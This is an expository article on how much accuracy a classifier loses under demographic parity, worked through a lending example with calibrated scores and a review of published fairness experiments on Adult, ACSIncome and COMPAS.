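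Any useful classifier under parity must have differences of this kind, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove a lower bound on their size. Under exact parity, the two groups' true positive rates or false positive rates must differ by at least the gap in base rates times the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate within either group.

The second classifier in the mortgage example of Bargh and colleagues satisfies parity. The two groups' base rates are about 23 points apart, and the classifier's true and false positive rates among experienced workers are 60 points apart, so either the true or the false positive rate must differ between the groups by at least 14 points. The false positive rates differ by 16 points, which is close to this minimum, and the true positive rates are equal.

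## The extra error for an imperfect classifier

Real lenders don't know who will repay, so they rely on scores, and most applicants fall between certain repayment and certain default. When a lender has to change its acceptance rate, the accuracy it loses depends on the scores of the applicants whose decisions change. If the scores are reliable, we can calculate the loss exactly.

A score is reliable here if it is *calibrated*, meaning that among the people who receive a score s, a share s have positive labels. Of 100 applicants with a calibrated score of 0.3, 30 would repay. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, call a score group-calibrated if this holds within each group, which is a stricter condition. Suppose 360 applicants have a score of 0.3 and 108 of them would repay, so the score is calibrated for the applicants as a whole. If 84 of the 240 applicants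 from group A would repay and 24 of the 120 from group B, the true repayment rate at that score is 35 percent in A and 20 percent in B. A lender that trusts the score will then underestimate the error added by lending to more people from B. The examples below assume that scores are calibrated in both groups, though scores estimated from limited data never quite are.

Take the same lender as before, with 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, but replace its perfect information with four possible scores:

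| Score | Applicants per 100 in A | Applicants per 100 in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| Expected repayers | 50 | 30 |

The bottom row is the sum of each score times the number of people who have it. In A, that is 27 + 12 + 9 + 2 = 50. As Benger and Ligett note, the average of a calibrated score always equals the base rate, so the base rates are still 50 and 30 percent.

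### The cost of one more acceptance

If the lender refuses an applicant with score s, the probability that this is a mistake is s. If it accepts the same applicant, the probability of a mistake is 1 − s. Changing a refusal into an acceptance therefore changes the expected number of errors by:

(1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s

Accepting someone with a score of 0.9 instead of rejecting them removes 0.8 of an error on average, and accepting someone with a score of 0.6 removes 0.2. Accepting someone with a score of 0.3 adds 0.4 of an error, and at 0.1 it adds 0.8. At 0.5, accepting and rejecting give the same expected error.

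A lender that refuses everybody makes one error for each repayer, so its error rate is the base rate. Accepting an applicant with score s then adds 1 − 2s to the expected number of errors. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, write the error in this form and use it to find the most accurate classifier under several fairness constraints. Without a constraint, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose score is above one half, since only those acceptances reduce the expected number of errors.

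In A, this means accepting the 30 people at 0.9 and the 20 at 0.6. The errors fall from 50 to 50 − 24 − 4 = 22. In B, it means accepting only the 10 people at 0.9, and the errors fall from 30 to 30 − 8 = 22. The lender is equally accurate in the two groups, but it accepts 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B.

Now suppose somebody imposes a different rate. The lender must either accept people below one half, which adds 1 − 2s errors for each of them, or refuse people above one half, which adds 2s − 1. Both are the distance of 2s from 1, so:

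extra error = the sum of |1 − 2s| over everyone whose decision changes

Dividing by the size of the group turns this into a share. *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) derives the same formula and describes |1 − 2s| as the original classifier's confidence in its decision. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) gives a version that also covers unequal misclassification costs. In that version, the loss from a fairness constraint is an average over the whole population, where each person whose decision changes contributes the distance between their score and the cut-off, and everyone else contributes zero. With equal costs, this measure counts each mistake as half, so doubling it gives the extra error as a share of the population.

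The formula applies to any set of changed decisions, but some sets add fewer errors than others. At a fixed acceptance rate, the lender makes the fewest errors by accepting people from the highest score down until it fills its quota. Benger and Ligett prove that this gives the highest precision possible from the scores at that rate. If the quota runs out partway through a batch of people with the same score, the lender chooses among them at random. The score of the last person accepted is the *marginal score*. For B, it is 0.9 at an acceptance rate of 10 percent and 0.3 at any rate above 10 percent, up to 70 percent.

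Working down the list this way, the lender first changes the decisions it was least sure about, those with scores nearest one half. Chen and colleagues mention evidence from university admissions that closing a gender gap typically disadvantages applicants with borderline academic ability. As the acceptance rate moves further, the lender must reverse decisions it was more confident about. Refusing the 20 people in A who score 0.6 adds 4 errors, and refusing another 20 who score 0.9 adds 16 more.

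### Why the best rate can differ from the base rate

The *accuracy-optimal rate* is the acceptance rate that gives the fewest errors for a given set of scores. It equals the share of people who score above one half. The base rate is the average score, so the two rates need not be equal.

In group A, the accuracy-optimal acceptance rate and the base rate both happen to be 50 percent. In group B, the accuracy-optimal rate is 10 percent and the base rate is 30 percent. Of B's 30 repayers, 18 are among the 60 people with a score of 0.3. The lender can't tell which 18 would repay, and lending to all 60 would mean 42 defaults and 18 good loans, so it refuses them all.

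If the lender raised group B's acceptance rate to the group's base rate of 30 percent, it would have to accept 20 more people with scores of 0.3. Each adds an expected 0.4 errors, so the total rises by 8, from 22 to 30. The error floor at that rate is zero, but only a lender with much better information could get near it. Accepting each group at its base rate is the most accurate policy for a perfect predictor, but for this lender it is 8 percentage points less accurate in group B than its current policy.

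The groups' base rates are 20 points apart, but the lender's accuracy-optimal acceptance rates are 40 points apart. A lender that wants only accuracy will turn a moderate difference in repayment into a larger difference in lending whenever most of the disadvantaged group's repayers score just below the cut-off. With other score distributions, the acceptance gap can be smaller than the base-rate gap.

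### A test that does worse than no test

Clinical psychologists have long worried that using an informative predictor can reduce accuracy. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that psychologists could often make accurate diagnoses from base rates alone, by predicting the more common outcome for everyone. To be worth using, a test "must make possible a greater number of correct decisions" than this method. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on new tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not check whether a test met this standard.

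The lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) give figures for one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. When 16 percent of test takers have the condition being tested for, a psychologist who flags everyone scoring 90 or more classifies 74 percent of test takers correctly, while one who flags nobody classifies 84 percent correctly.

The rule for one more acceptance explains the difference. Out of 100 people, the psychologist flags about 42. They include all 16 who have the condition, so the 26 errors are all false alarms. That is the fewest errors possible when 42 percent are flagged and 16 percent have the condition. But only 38 percent of the flagged people have the condition, which is below one half, so each flag adds 1 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.24 of an error on average. The 42 flags therefore add about 10 errors to the 16 that the psychologist would make by flagging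 nobody. With a stricter cutting score of 100, half of the flagged people have the condition, and testing is exactly as accurate as not testing. In a population where 45 percent have the condition, the cutting score of 90 is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for predicting that nobody has it.

Meehl and Rosen were writing about tests with badly chosen cutting scores, but an imposed acceptance rate can produce the same result even with a good test. Without an imposed rate, the lender makes 22 errors per 100 people in group B using its scores, compared with 30 if it refused everyone. At an imposed acceptance rate of 30 percent, it also makes 30 errors, so the scores no longer improve on refusing everyone. At any higher rate, refusing everyone in B would be more accurate.

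### Floor, total error and extra error

Suppose the lender has to accept half of group B to match its rate in group A. It must accept 40 more people, all with a score of 0.3. The table compares this acceptance rate with the lender's original rate and B's base rate, per 100 applicants.

| Acceptance rate in B | False positives | False negatives | Total error | Floor | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
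| 10% | 1 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| 50% | 29 | 9 | 38 | 20 | 16 |

At a 50 percent acceptance rate, the floor is 20 errors, the total error is 38 and the extra error is 16. The floor is 20 because even a lender that knew exactly who would repay would have to make 50 loans to a group with 30 repayers. This lender makes 38 errors because its scores can't separate repayers from defaulters at 0.3, so it rejects 9 people who would have repaid and makes 9 more bad loans in their place. It already made 22 errors before the rate requirement, so the requirement adds 16.

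The floor is 20 points at both the original rate and the new one, because 10 and 50 percent are equally far from the base rate of 30. Estimating the requirement's accuracy loss from the change in the floor would therefore give zero. However, the kind of error changes. Before, nearly all the errors were missed repayers. The 40 additional loans reach 12 of those repayers, which removes 12 errors, and go to 28 people who default, which adds 28, so the extra error is 16.

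### The best common rate

Demographic parity requires the lender to accept both groups at the same rate. If the lender raises that rate by one point, it accepts 8 more people from A and 2 more from B. The change in errors is 8 × (1 − 2s_A) + 2 × (1 − 2s_B), where s_A and s_B are the groups' marginal scores. A small increase in the common rate therefore reduces the total error as long as the average of the marginal scores, weighted by group size, is above one half. The best common rate is where this average crosses one half.

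For the lender, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Up to a rate of 10 percent, the marginal score is 0.9 in both groups. Between 10 and 30 percent, it is 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, and the weighted average is 0.78. Between 30 and 50 percent, the scores are 0.6 and 0.3, and the average is 0.54, still just above one half. Beyond 50 percent, both scores are 0.3, below one half, so the best common rate is 50 percent.

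| Common rate | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Extra error | Extra error for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 22% | 38.0% | 16.0 points | 36 points |
| 30% | 26% | 30% | 26.8% | 4.8 points | 16 points |
| 40% | 24% | 34% | 26.0% | 4.0 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 22% | 38% | 25.2% | 3.2 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 26% | 42% | 29.2% | 7.2 points | 14 points |

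The overall error rate rises from 22 percent without the constraint to 25.2 percent at the best common acceptance rate. Among 1,000 applicants, the lender accepts 80 more people from group B, who add an average of 0.4 errors each, or 32 in total. This raises the error rate in B from 22 to 38 percent, while nothing changes in group A.

Between the two base rates, the target affects this lender's accuracy much less than a perfect predictor's. Lowering the target from 50 to 30 percent reduces the perfect predictor's accuracy by another 12 points but this lender's by only 1.6. The people in A whom the lender would start refusing have a score of 0.6, so it was never very sure about them. Accuracy falls quickly once the target is below or above both base rates, because the lender has to refuse people in A with a score of 0.9 or accept people in both groups with a score of 0.3.

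The earlier rules for a perfect predictor are special cases. With perfect information, a group's marginal score is 1 until the lender has accepted all its repayers, and 0 after that. The weighted average is therefore below one half when more than half of the applicants belong to groups whose repayers have all been accepted.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A lender that accepts 50 percent of both groups has to use different thresholds for them. It accepts people in B at 0.3 and refuses people in A at the same score. Zeng and colleagues work out how far apart the thresholds should be. They show that the most accurate classifier under parity accepts a person whose score is above:

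1/2 + t / (2 × group share), in the group with the higher acceptance rate

1/2 − t / (2 × group share), in the group with the lower acceptance rate

The group share is the fraction of all applicants who belong to the group, and t is a tuning parameter, not the target rate. The value of t starts at zero, which gives every group the ordinary threshold of one half, and increases until the acceptance rates are equal.

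For the lender, the right value is t = 0.08. Group A's threshold becomes 0.5 + 0.08/1.6 = 0.55, and group B's becomes 0.5 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.3. The lender accepts everyone in A at 0.9 or 0.6, which is 50 percent of the group. In B, the 10 people at 0.9 are above the threshold and the 60 people at 0.3 are exactly on it, so the lender has to choose 40 of those 60 by lot to reach 50 percent. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) includes this kind of lottery in its formula for the optimal classifier. The 2024 paper leaves it to an appendix and assumes in its main text that ties have probability zero. The first formula in a corollary of the 2024 paper also omits the 2 in the denominator. With t = 0.08, that would put B's threshold at 0.1, and the lender would accept 70 percent of the group.

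The size-weighted average of the two thresholds is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5. With two groups, the average is always one half because multiplying each shift by its group's share gives +t/2 for one group and −t/2 for the other, and these cancel. With three or more groups, each group has its own value of t, and Zeng and colleagues prove that these values add up to zero, so the thresholds again average one half. This is also the condition for the best common rate.

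Group B's threshold moves by 0.2 and group A's by only 0.05, a quarter as much, because A has four times as many people. To narrow the gap in acceptance rates by one point, the lender can accept 2 more people from B or refuse 8 more from A. Accepting 2 people with scores of 0.3 adds 0.8 errors on average, while refusing 8 people with scores of 0.6 would add 1.6. Each acceptance in B adds twice as much error as each refusal in A, but the lender needs only a quarter as many. Refusing 8 people from A would add the same 0.8 errors (8 × 0.1) only if their scores were 0.55, which is where the formula puts A's threshold.

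This means that t is the accuracy the lender loses by closing the last point of the gap in acceptance rates. The rates start 40 points apart, and closing each point lowers accuracy by 0.08 points, for a total loss of 3.2 points. The loss per point is constant here only because all the additional people have the same score. Zeng and colleagues prove that in general it never falls as the gap narrows, and Menon and Williamson have a similar result.

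As with perfect information, the errors that parity adds tend to fall on the minority. The smaller the minority, the further its threshold moves compared with the majority's.

### A lender that sees only the score

To set separate thresholds, the lender must know and use each applicant's group. Zeng and colleagues point out that there may be legal or ethical reasons not to. Like Menon and Williamson, they derive the best classifier for a lender that doesn't use group membership. Its threshold depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group, given what the lender can see, and is higher for applicants who probably belong to the group with the higher acceptance rate.

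The extra error can be much larger if the lender sees only the scores and must treat everyone with the same score alike. Everyone who scores 0.6 is from A. Of the 360 people who score 0.3, a third are from B, compared with a fifth of all applicants. So refusing people at 0.6 lowers A's acceptance rate and leaves B's unchanged, while accepting people at 0.3 raises B's rate faster than A's.

The most accurate way to reach parity is to accept everyone at 0.9, refuse everyone at 0.6 and accept two thirds of the people at 0.3 by lot. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50 percent, as with separate thresholds, but the overall error is 34.8 percent instead of 25.2. The extra error is therefore 12.8 points instead of 3.2. The lender refuses 160 people who have a 60 percent chance of repaying and accepts 240 who have a 30 percent chance, only because the score is informative about their group.

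Lenders usually have more information than one score, and some of it may predict group membership better, which would reduce the accuracy loss. Chen and colleagues designed a method that uses such information to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. It then reverses the decisions with the largest effect on the acceptance gap relative to the classifier's confidence. The lender doesn't need to record anyone's group when it makes a decision, but its decisions still depend partly on an estimate of it.

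### More or less than a perfect predictor loses

At its best common rate, the lender loses 3.2 points of accuracy, while a perfect predictor with the same base rates loses 4. But an imperfect classifier does not always lose less than a perfect one, even though it has less accuracy to lose.

Demographic parity adds less error for the lender than for the perfect predictor, even though the lender's acceptance rates start 40 points apart and the perfect predictor's start 20 points apart. Each extra person the lender accepts adds 0.4 errors on average, while each extra person the perfect predictor accepts is a certain default. Per 100 people in B, the lender makes 40 × 0.4 = 16 extra errors and the perfect predictor makes 20 × 1 = 20. Multiplying by B's share of the applicants gives an increase in the overall error rate of 3.2 points for the lender and 4 points for the perfect predictor.

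A different set of scores reverses the result. Suppose everyone in A has a score of 0.6 and everyone in B has a score of 0, so the base rates are 60 percent and zero. Without a constraint, the lender accepts all of A and none of B. It is wrong about 40 percent of A and nobody in B, for an overall error of 32 percent. Under parity, the weighted average of the marginal scores is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 at every rate. This is below one half, so the best common rate is zero. Refusing everyone gives an error of 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent, which is 16 points higher than without parity. A perfect predictor would set the common rate at A's base rate of 60 percent and lend to 60 percent of B, so parity would add only 0.2 × 60 = 12 points of error.

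In this example, the lender reverses 800 decisions, each adding 0.2 expected errors, while the perfect predictor reverses 120, each adding one error. The scores in group A separate applicants so poorly that the lender accepted the whole group because a modest majority qualified, which left the two groups' acceptance rates 100 percentage points apart. Neither the base rates nor the perfect predictor's loss would reveal this gap.

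The extra error can also be zero. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's group, so it gives everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.3. Both scores are calibrated. Refusing everyone in B minimizes the error there, and accepting or refusing everyone in A gives the same expected error. The lender can therefore refuse everyone in both groups, which satisfies parity with no extra error. The overall error is 46 percent.

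Set beside the other lenders with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, this one shows why a small accuracy loss is not always good news:

| What the lender knows | Error without parity | Error at the best common rate | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only each person's group | 46% | 46% | 0 points |
| The four scores and the group | 22% | 25.2% | 3.2 points |
| Who will repay | 0% | 4% | 4 points |

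In this table, better information raises the extra error from parity but lowers the total error under parity. A lender that compared only the last column might therefore prefer the useless scores. Better information can never raise the smallest possible error under parity, because a lender could ignore it, but it can raise or lower the extra error.

### When the two errors have different costs

The cut-off of one half comes from counting false positives and false negatives equally. If they have different costs, the cut-off becomes:

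c = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Vrieze explains the idea with an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 15 units, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 47. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, the expected loss is 0.3 × 47 = 14.1 from leaving the umbrella at home and 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 from taking it. Taking it is better even though rain is unlikely, because 30 percent is above the cut-off of 15/62, or about 24 percent.

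Zeng and colleagues show that the same results hold with c in place of one half. Accepting a person with score s changes the total cost in proportion to c − s, and the groups' thresholds move above or below c. The best common acceptance rate is the one at which the size-weighted marginal score crosses c.

If a default loses a lender six times what a good loan earns, c is 6/7, or about 0.86. Without a constraint, the lender accepts only the people at 0.9, who are 30 percent of A and 10 percent of B. Under parity, the weighted marginal score is 0.9 up to a rate of 10 percent and 0.78 just beyond it, so the best common rate is 10 percent, down from the 50 percent that makes the fewest errors. The lender refuses 160 people in A who have a 90 percent chance of repaying, because accepting them would mean also lending to people in B at 0.3. Its profit falls from 78 to 30 times the earnings from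 one good loan. At a common rate of 50 percent, it would lose 522 times those earnings.

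## Measured costs on income and recidivism data

On real data, the accuracy lost to parity depends mostly on how many people have scores near one half, which can't be worked out from base rates alone. Researchers measure the loss by training a model, making it accept groups at similar rates, and counting its mistakes on people outside the training data. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto also let the user choose the common rate, which most such experiments do not.

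### Training towards a chosen rate

Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a good enough model, trained on data that already satisfied parity, would learn to satisfy it too. Real data rarely satisfy parity, so the researchers imagine a second, latent (unobserved) label for each person, the *target label*, with the same share of positives in every group. The user chooses this share, called the target rate t.

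The target labels should contradict the recorded ones as rarely as possible. Equations 20 and 21 of *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* contain the rule for a group with base rate p:

- If t is above p, every positive label stays positive, and a negative label becomes positive with probability (t − p) / (1 − p).
- If t is below p, every negative label stays negative, and a positive label stays positive with probability t / p.

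The lender has base rates of 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, and a target of 40 percent. In A, each repayer keeps the positive label with probability 40/50, so 10 in 100 applicants change from positive to negative. In B, each of the 70 non-repayers becomes positive with probability 10/70, so 10 in 100 change from negative to positive. Both groups end up with 40 positive labels per 100 applicants. The number of changed labels in each group equals the error floor at the 40 percent rate, so no other rule could change fewer.

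An older method by Kamiran and Calders trains a first classifier, ranks people with it and flips the training labels of those closest to the cut-off. Kehrenberg and colleagues instead use the probabilities to translate the model's predictions about target labels into predictions about recorded labels, which they can check. They never have to decide whose label to flip.

In A, everybody with a positive target label has a positive recorded label, and so do 10 of the 60 people with a negative target label. In B, 30 of the 40 people with a positive target label have a positive recorded one, and nobody with a negative target label does. If the model gives an applicant a probability q of a positive target label, the probability of a positive recorded label is therefore:

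q + (1 − q)/6, for an applicant from A

0.75 × q, for an applicant from B

Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded labels as well as possible. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to an applicant from B deserving a loan, and the record shows a default. Ordinary training would penalize this heavily, but here the penalty is mild because the formula assigns such applicants a one-in-four chance of default. After training, the lender accepts everybody with q above one half. The lender needs to know each person's group during training but not when making decisions.

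### How far the cut-offs move

The 2020 article also measures how far the flipping rule moves each group's cut-off. An applicant from A with a score of s has a positive target label with probability 0.8 × s, which passes one half at s = 0.625 instead of 0.5. For B the probability is s + (1 − s)/7, which passes one half at about 0.417. The cut-offs have moved by 0.125 and 0.083. The same steps with p and t in place of the numbers give the general shift:

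(t − p) / (2 × (1 − t)), if t is above p

(p − t) / (2 × t), if t is below p

Equation 23 in the article swaps the conditions of these two formulas. It gives shifts of −0.083 for A and −0.125 for B, but a distance can't be negative. This looks like a typesetting error, because the researchers recommend the higher of the two base rates as the target that minimizes the sum of the shifts, which agrees with the correct formulas. With the base rates in their income data, 15.6 and 26.7 percent, the correct formulas give a sum of 0.08 at the higher rate and 0.36 at the lower. With the printed formulas, even without the minus signs, the sum would be smaller at the lower rate.

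None of this guarantees that the model accepts a share t of each group. Suppose the lender's scores are the four from the last section (0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the target is 40 percent, and the model knows each applicant's group and fits the data as well as the training formulas allow. Applicants from A then get target-label probabilities of 0.88, 0.52, 0.16 and 0. In B, where nobody has a score of 0.6, the probabilities are 1, 0.4 and 0.13. They average 42 percent in A and 38 percent in B, close to the target. But the lender accepts only people above one half, who make up 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B, exactly as before the intervention. (The cut-offs differ a little from 0.625 and 0.417. The flipping rule treats the target label as a noisy copy of the recorded one, and the training formulas do the opposite.)

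So the target rate controls the average probability, whereas the acceptance rate depends on how many people have a probability above one half. A group's base rate differs from its accuracy-optimal rate for the same reason. Scores in real data are spread more evenly than in this example, and there the method does move acceptance rates, but it tends to undershoot the target. When the researchers set a target of 20 percent in their income experiment, the model accepted about 15 percent. They attribute the shortfall to imperfect classifiers, which fits this account because with perfect predictions the average probability would equal the acceptance rate.

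### The Adult experiment

Kehrenberg and colleagues used the Adult dataset, 33,561 US census records in which people who earn more than $50,000 a year have positive labels. They removed 2,399 records with missing values, took either race or gender as the group, and repeated each run 10 times with different random train-test splits. For race, the candidate target acceptance rates were 0.156 (the lower base rate), 0.211 (the average) and 0.267 (the higher base rate). The main results use the average.

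The experiments used logistic regressions and Gaussian processes, which are more flexible models whose probabilities tend to be well calibrated. The table compares each model with its target-label version. The acceptance ratio is the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group, so parity is a ratio of 1. The ordinary test set comes from the 2019 preprint and the resampled one from the 2020 article.

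| Model | Ratio, ordinary test set | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Ratio, resampled test set | Accuracy, resampled test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: Gaussian process | 0.56 | 85.3% | 0.80 | 88.8% |
| Race: with target labels | 0.62 | 85.3% | 0.86 | 88.8% |
| Race: logistic regression | 0.57 | 84.6% | 0.83 | 88.4% |
| Race: with target labels | 0.73 | 84.4% | 0.90 | 87.4% |
| Gender: Gaussian process | 0.32 | 85.4% | 0.54 | 90.0% |
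| Gender: with target labels | 0.65 | 84.6% | 0.87 | 90.2% |
| Gender: logistic regression | 0.33 | 84.7% | 0.52 | 89.8% |
| Gender: with target labels | 0.67 | 83.9% | 0.93 | 88.6% |

On the ordinary test set, the target labels lower accuracy by at most 0.8 points, but none of these models comes close to parity. Models that could also see each person's group when making decisions came closer. For race, the logistic regression with this access reached a ratio of 1.03 with 84.3 percent accuracy, 0.3 points below the unconstrained model. For gender, where the gap is larger, the ratio reached only 0.71 and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The preprint therefore has one result at parity, and its other results fall short of parity and so understate the accuracy lost by reaching it.

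The 0.3-point loss in accuracy is also much smaller than the error floor. A model that accepted exactly 21.1 percent of each racial group would make at least 5.5 errors per 100 people in each group. The unconstrained logistic regression already made 15.4 errors per 100 people, and the new acceptance rate mostly turned some of its avoidable errors into unavoidable ones.

When Kehrenberg and colleagues varied the target rate in the preprint, accuracy changed but the acceptance ratio barely did. In the 2020 article, the best combination of accuracy and fairness usually came from a target near the average of the two base rates, around 20 percent for both race and gender.

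### A test set with equal base rates

For the 2020 article, the researchers balanced the test set before measuring anything. Among people with positive labels, they randomly discarded members of whichever group was larger until both groups were the same size, then did the same among people with negative labels. The resulting groups had equal sizes and equal base rates.

Applied to the lender's 1,000 applicants, this procedure keeps everybody in B, 60 repayers and 140 non-repayers, and cuts A from 400 repayers and 400 non-repayers to the same 60 and 140. The overall base rate falls from 46 to 30 percent, so a lender that refused everybody would be right 70 percent of the time instead of 54. A similar fall in the base rate probably explains why every model in the table is more accurate on the resampled test set, since positive labels are already scarce in the Adult data.

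Resampling also changes the repayment rate at a given score. It keeps 15 percent of A's repayers but 35 percent of its non-repayers. Of the 160 applicants in A with a score of 0.6, 96 would repay. After resampling, about 14 repayers and 22 non-repayers remain, so the repayment rate falls from 60 to 39 percent. Refusing these applicants instead of accepting them adds 32 errors on the original data but removes 8 on the resampled data. A lender that reaches parity partly by refusing borderline applicants from A therefore looks better on the resampled data than on the original.

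Resampling also has an effect in the other direction. Each person accepted from B at a score of 0.3 adds as many errors as before, but B is now half of the test set instead of a fifth. For the lender, the extra error falls from 4.8 points to 2 at a common rate of 30 percent but rises from 3.2 points to 8 at 50 percent, so the best target for the original applicants is a poor one for the resampled applicants.

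The results on Adult are also mixed. With the Gaussian process, parity for gender lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on the ordinary test set but raises it by 0.2 on the resampled one, so parity does not seem to reduce accuracy there. With logistic regression, the loss is larger on the resampled set, rising from 0.8 to 1.2 points for gender and from 0.2 to 1 point for race, although the runs vary by about a point. The researchers report that all the fairness methods they tried, including those developed by other research groups, benefited from the resampling.

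Resampling the test set also changes the acceptance ratios. For the unconstrained Gaussian process, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates is 0.32 on the ordinary test set and 0.54 on the resampled one, although the classifier makes decisions the same way on both. Most of the high-earning men are missing from the resampled set, so a ratio of 0.87 there does not mean 0.87 among real applicants. Whether such a test set is a fair way to evaluate a classifier depends on what one believes about the recorded labels.

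### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Researchers now often use ACSIncome, a more recent dataset of US incomes, alongside or instead of Adult. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) measured the effect of several fairness constraints on ACSIncome, with five groups, and on COMPAS, a dataset about people arrested in the US. The positive label in COMPAS is usually a new arrest within two years, so equal acceptance rates there mean that the model flags the same share of each group.

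Jiang and Dobriban trained a small neural network on 30 percent of each dataset, used 35 percent to set the group thresholds and tested the result on the remaining 35 percent. They repeated this with 50 random seeds. To impose parity, they used Xian and Zhao's method, which adjusts a trained model's decisions, and allowed the groups' acceptance rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points.

On ACSIncome, accuracy fell from 79 to 78 percent as the gap between the groups' acceptance rates shrank from 25 points to 6. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68 to 67 percent as the gap shrank from 28 points to 6. These accuracies are rounded to whole points, so the actual loss on each dataset could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 2 points.

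The small accuracy loss on COMPAS suggests that the model was unsure about the people whose decisions changed. If the two groups were about equally large, closing 22 points of the gap changed the decisions of about 11 percent of all people. A 1-point loss is then roughly 0.09 additional errors per changed decision, which corresponds to scores of about 0.45 or 0.55. A model that is right only 68 percent of the time gives many people scores like these.

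Parity also widened the precision gap between groups, from 7 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 23 to 35 on ACSIncome. When Jiang and Dobriban required similar acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision at once, accuracy dropped to 61 percent on COMPAS and 69 percent on ACSIncome. An oracle that chose its thresholds using the test data reached only 62 and 69 percent, so most of the loss comes from combining the constraints, and a better algorithm would not recover much of it.

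Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) report the most detailed figures for Adult in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*. They predicted income from only three features (age, years of education and weekly working hours), so their accuracy is lower than in the table above. With a permitted gap of 14 points between women and men, their classifier was 80.8 percent accurate. With a permitted gap of zero, it was 79.1 percent accurate, and a gap of 0.8 points remained on new data. Tightening the limit from 14 to 12 points lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while each 2-point step from 8 down to zero lowered it by 0.3. This matches their theory, which predicts that closing the last part of a gap lowers accuracy at least as much as closing the first.

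The same pattern helps explain some very low estimates of the accuracy loss. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) run a trained model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and average the two predictions. On Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original models, but the method closed at most 38 percent of the parity gap, presumably the part that reduces accuracy least. Averaging produces exact parity only if the other features carry no information about the group, and Arévalo and Oliva note that they do carry such information in all three datasets.

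Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tested several methods on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face images. They summarize each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against parity gap, which helps rank the methods but doesn't give a single cost of parity. They prove that the accuracy a model regains when the constraint is relaxed equals the sum of |1 − 2s| over the people whose decisions change, the same formula as for the extra error. They use this result to design a training method that gathers people's scores near the thresholds that parity requires. For a given accuracy at parity, this makes the model more accurate without the constraint, so of two models that are equally accurate at parity, the one with the larger extra error is better.

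The results tables of Jiang and Dobriban and of Zeng and colleagues report the gap between the groups' acceptance rates but not the common rate they approach. For the lender, parity lowers accuracy by 3.2 points at a common rate of 50 percent and by 16 points at 10 percent. The losses of 1 to 2 points in these studies were therefore measured at whatever rate the algorithm chose to keep errors low. An organization whose rate is set by a budget or a number of vacancies could lose much more accuracy.

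### Measuring the cost for one's own classifier

An organization can measure its own accuracy cost from its existing scores for people who were not in the training data, along with their labels and groups.

The lender should first check calibration separately in each group by sorting people into score bands and comparing each band's average score with its share of positive labels. If applicants from B with a score of 0.3 repay only 20 percent of the time, each extra acceptance adds 0.6 errors instead of 0.4, so the 80 extra acceptances in B would add 48 errors instead of 32. Recalibrating the scores within each group corrects the estimate of added errors and may also change which common acceptance rate is best.

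Next, the organization varies the common rate from 0 to 100 percent. At each rate, it ranks each group by score, accepts that share from the top, breaks ties by lot and counts the errors. Ranking reaches every rate exactly, which target-label training does not. The organization then plots overall error against the common rate. The height of this curve above the unconstrained classifier's error is the extra error at each rate.

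The lender's error is nearly constant between acceptance rates of 30 and 50 percent, so the lender could choose any rate in that range for other reasons and lose little accuracy. Reporting only the figure for the best rate would hide this. If the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the same sweep can use total cost instead of total error.

Two precautions matter when the loss is small. The first is to choose the best rate and measure the loss on separate data, as Jiang and Dobriban did, because using the same people for both makes the loss look too small. The second is to compare accuracy with and without the constraint on the same people. In the lender's case, the constraint changes only 80 decisions, and each change adds or removes one error. The total of 32 extra errors has a standard deviation of about 8 from chance alone, so a test on 1,000 people would measure a loss of 3.2 points,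 give or take 0.8. If the lender instead measured accuracy on 1,000 people without the constraint and on a different 1,000 with it, the uncertainty would be about 1.9 points, more than half the loss.

### What a limited sample adds

So far the thresholds have come from known shares of people at each score, but in practice a lender has to estimate those shares from the applicants it has seen. If it sets the threshold so that half of a sample of 200 people from B pass, the share of future applicants from B who pass will typically differ from half by 3 or 4 percentage points. Parity then holds only roughly, and the lender changes some decisions that it should have left alone.

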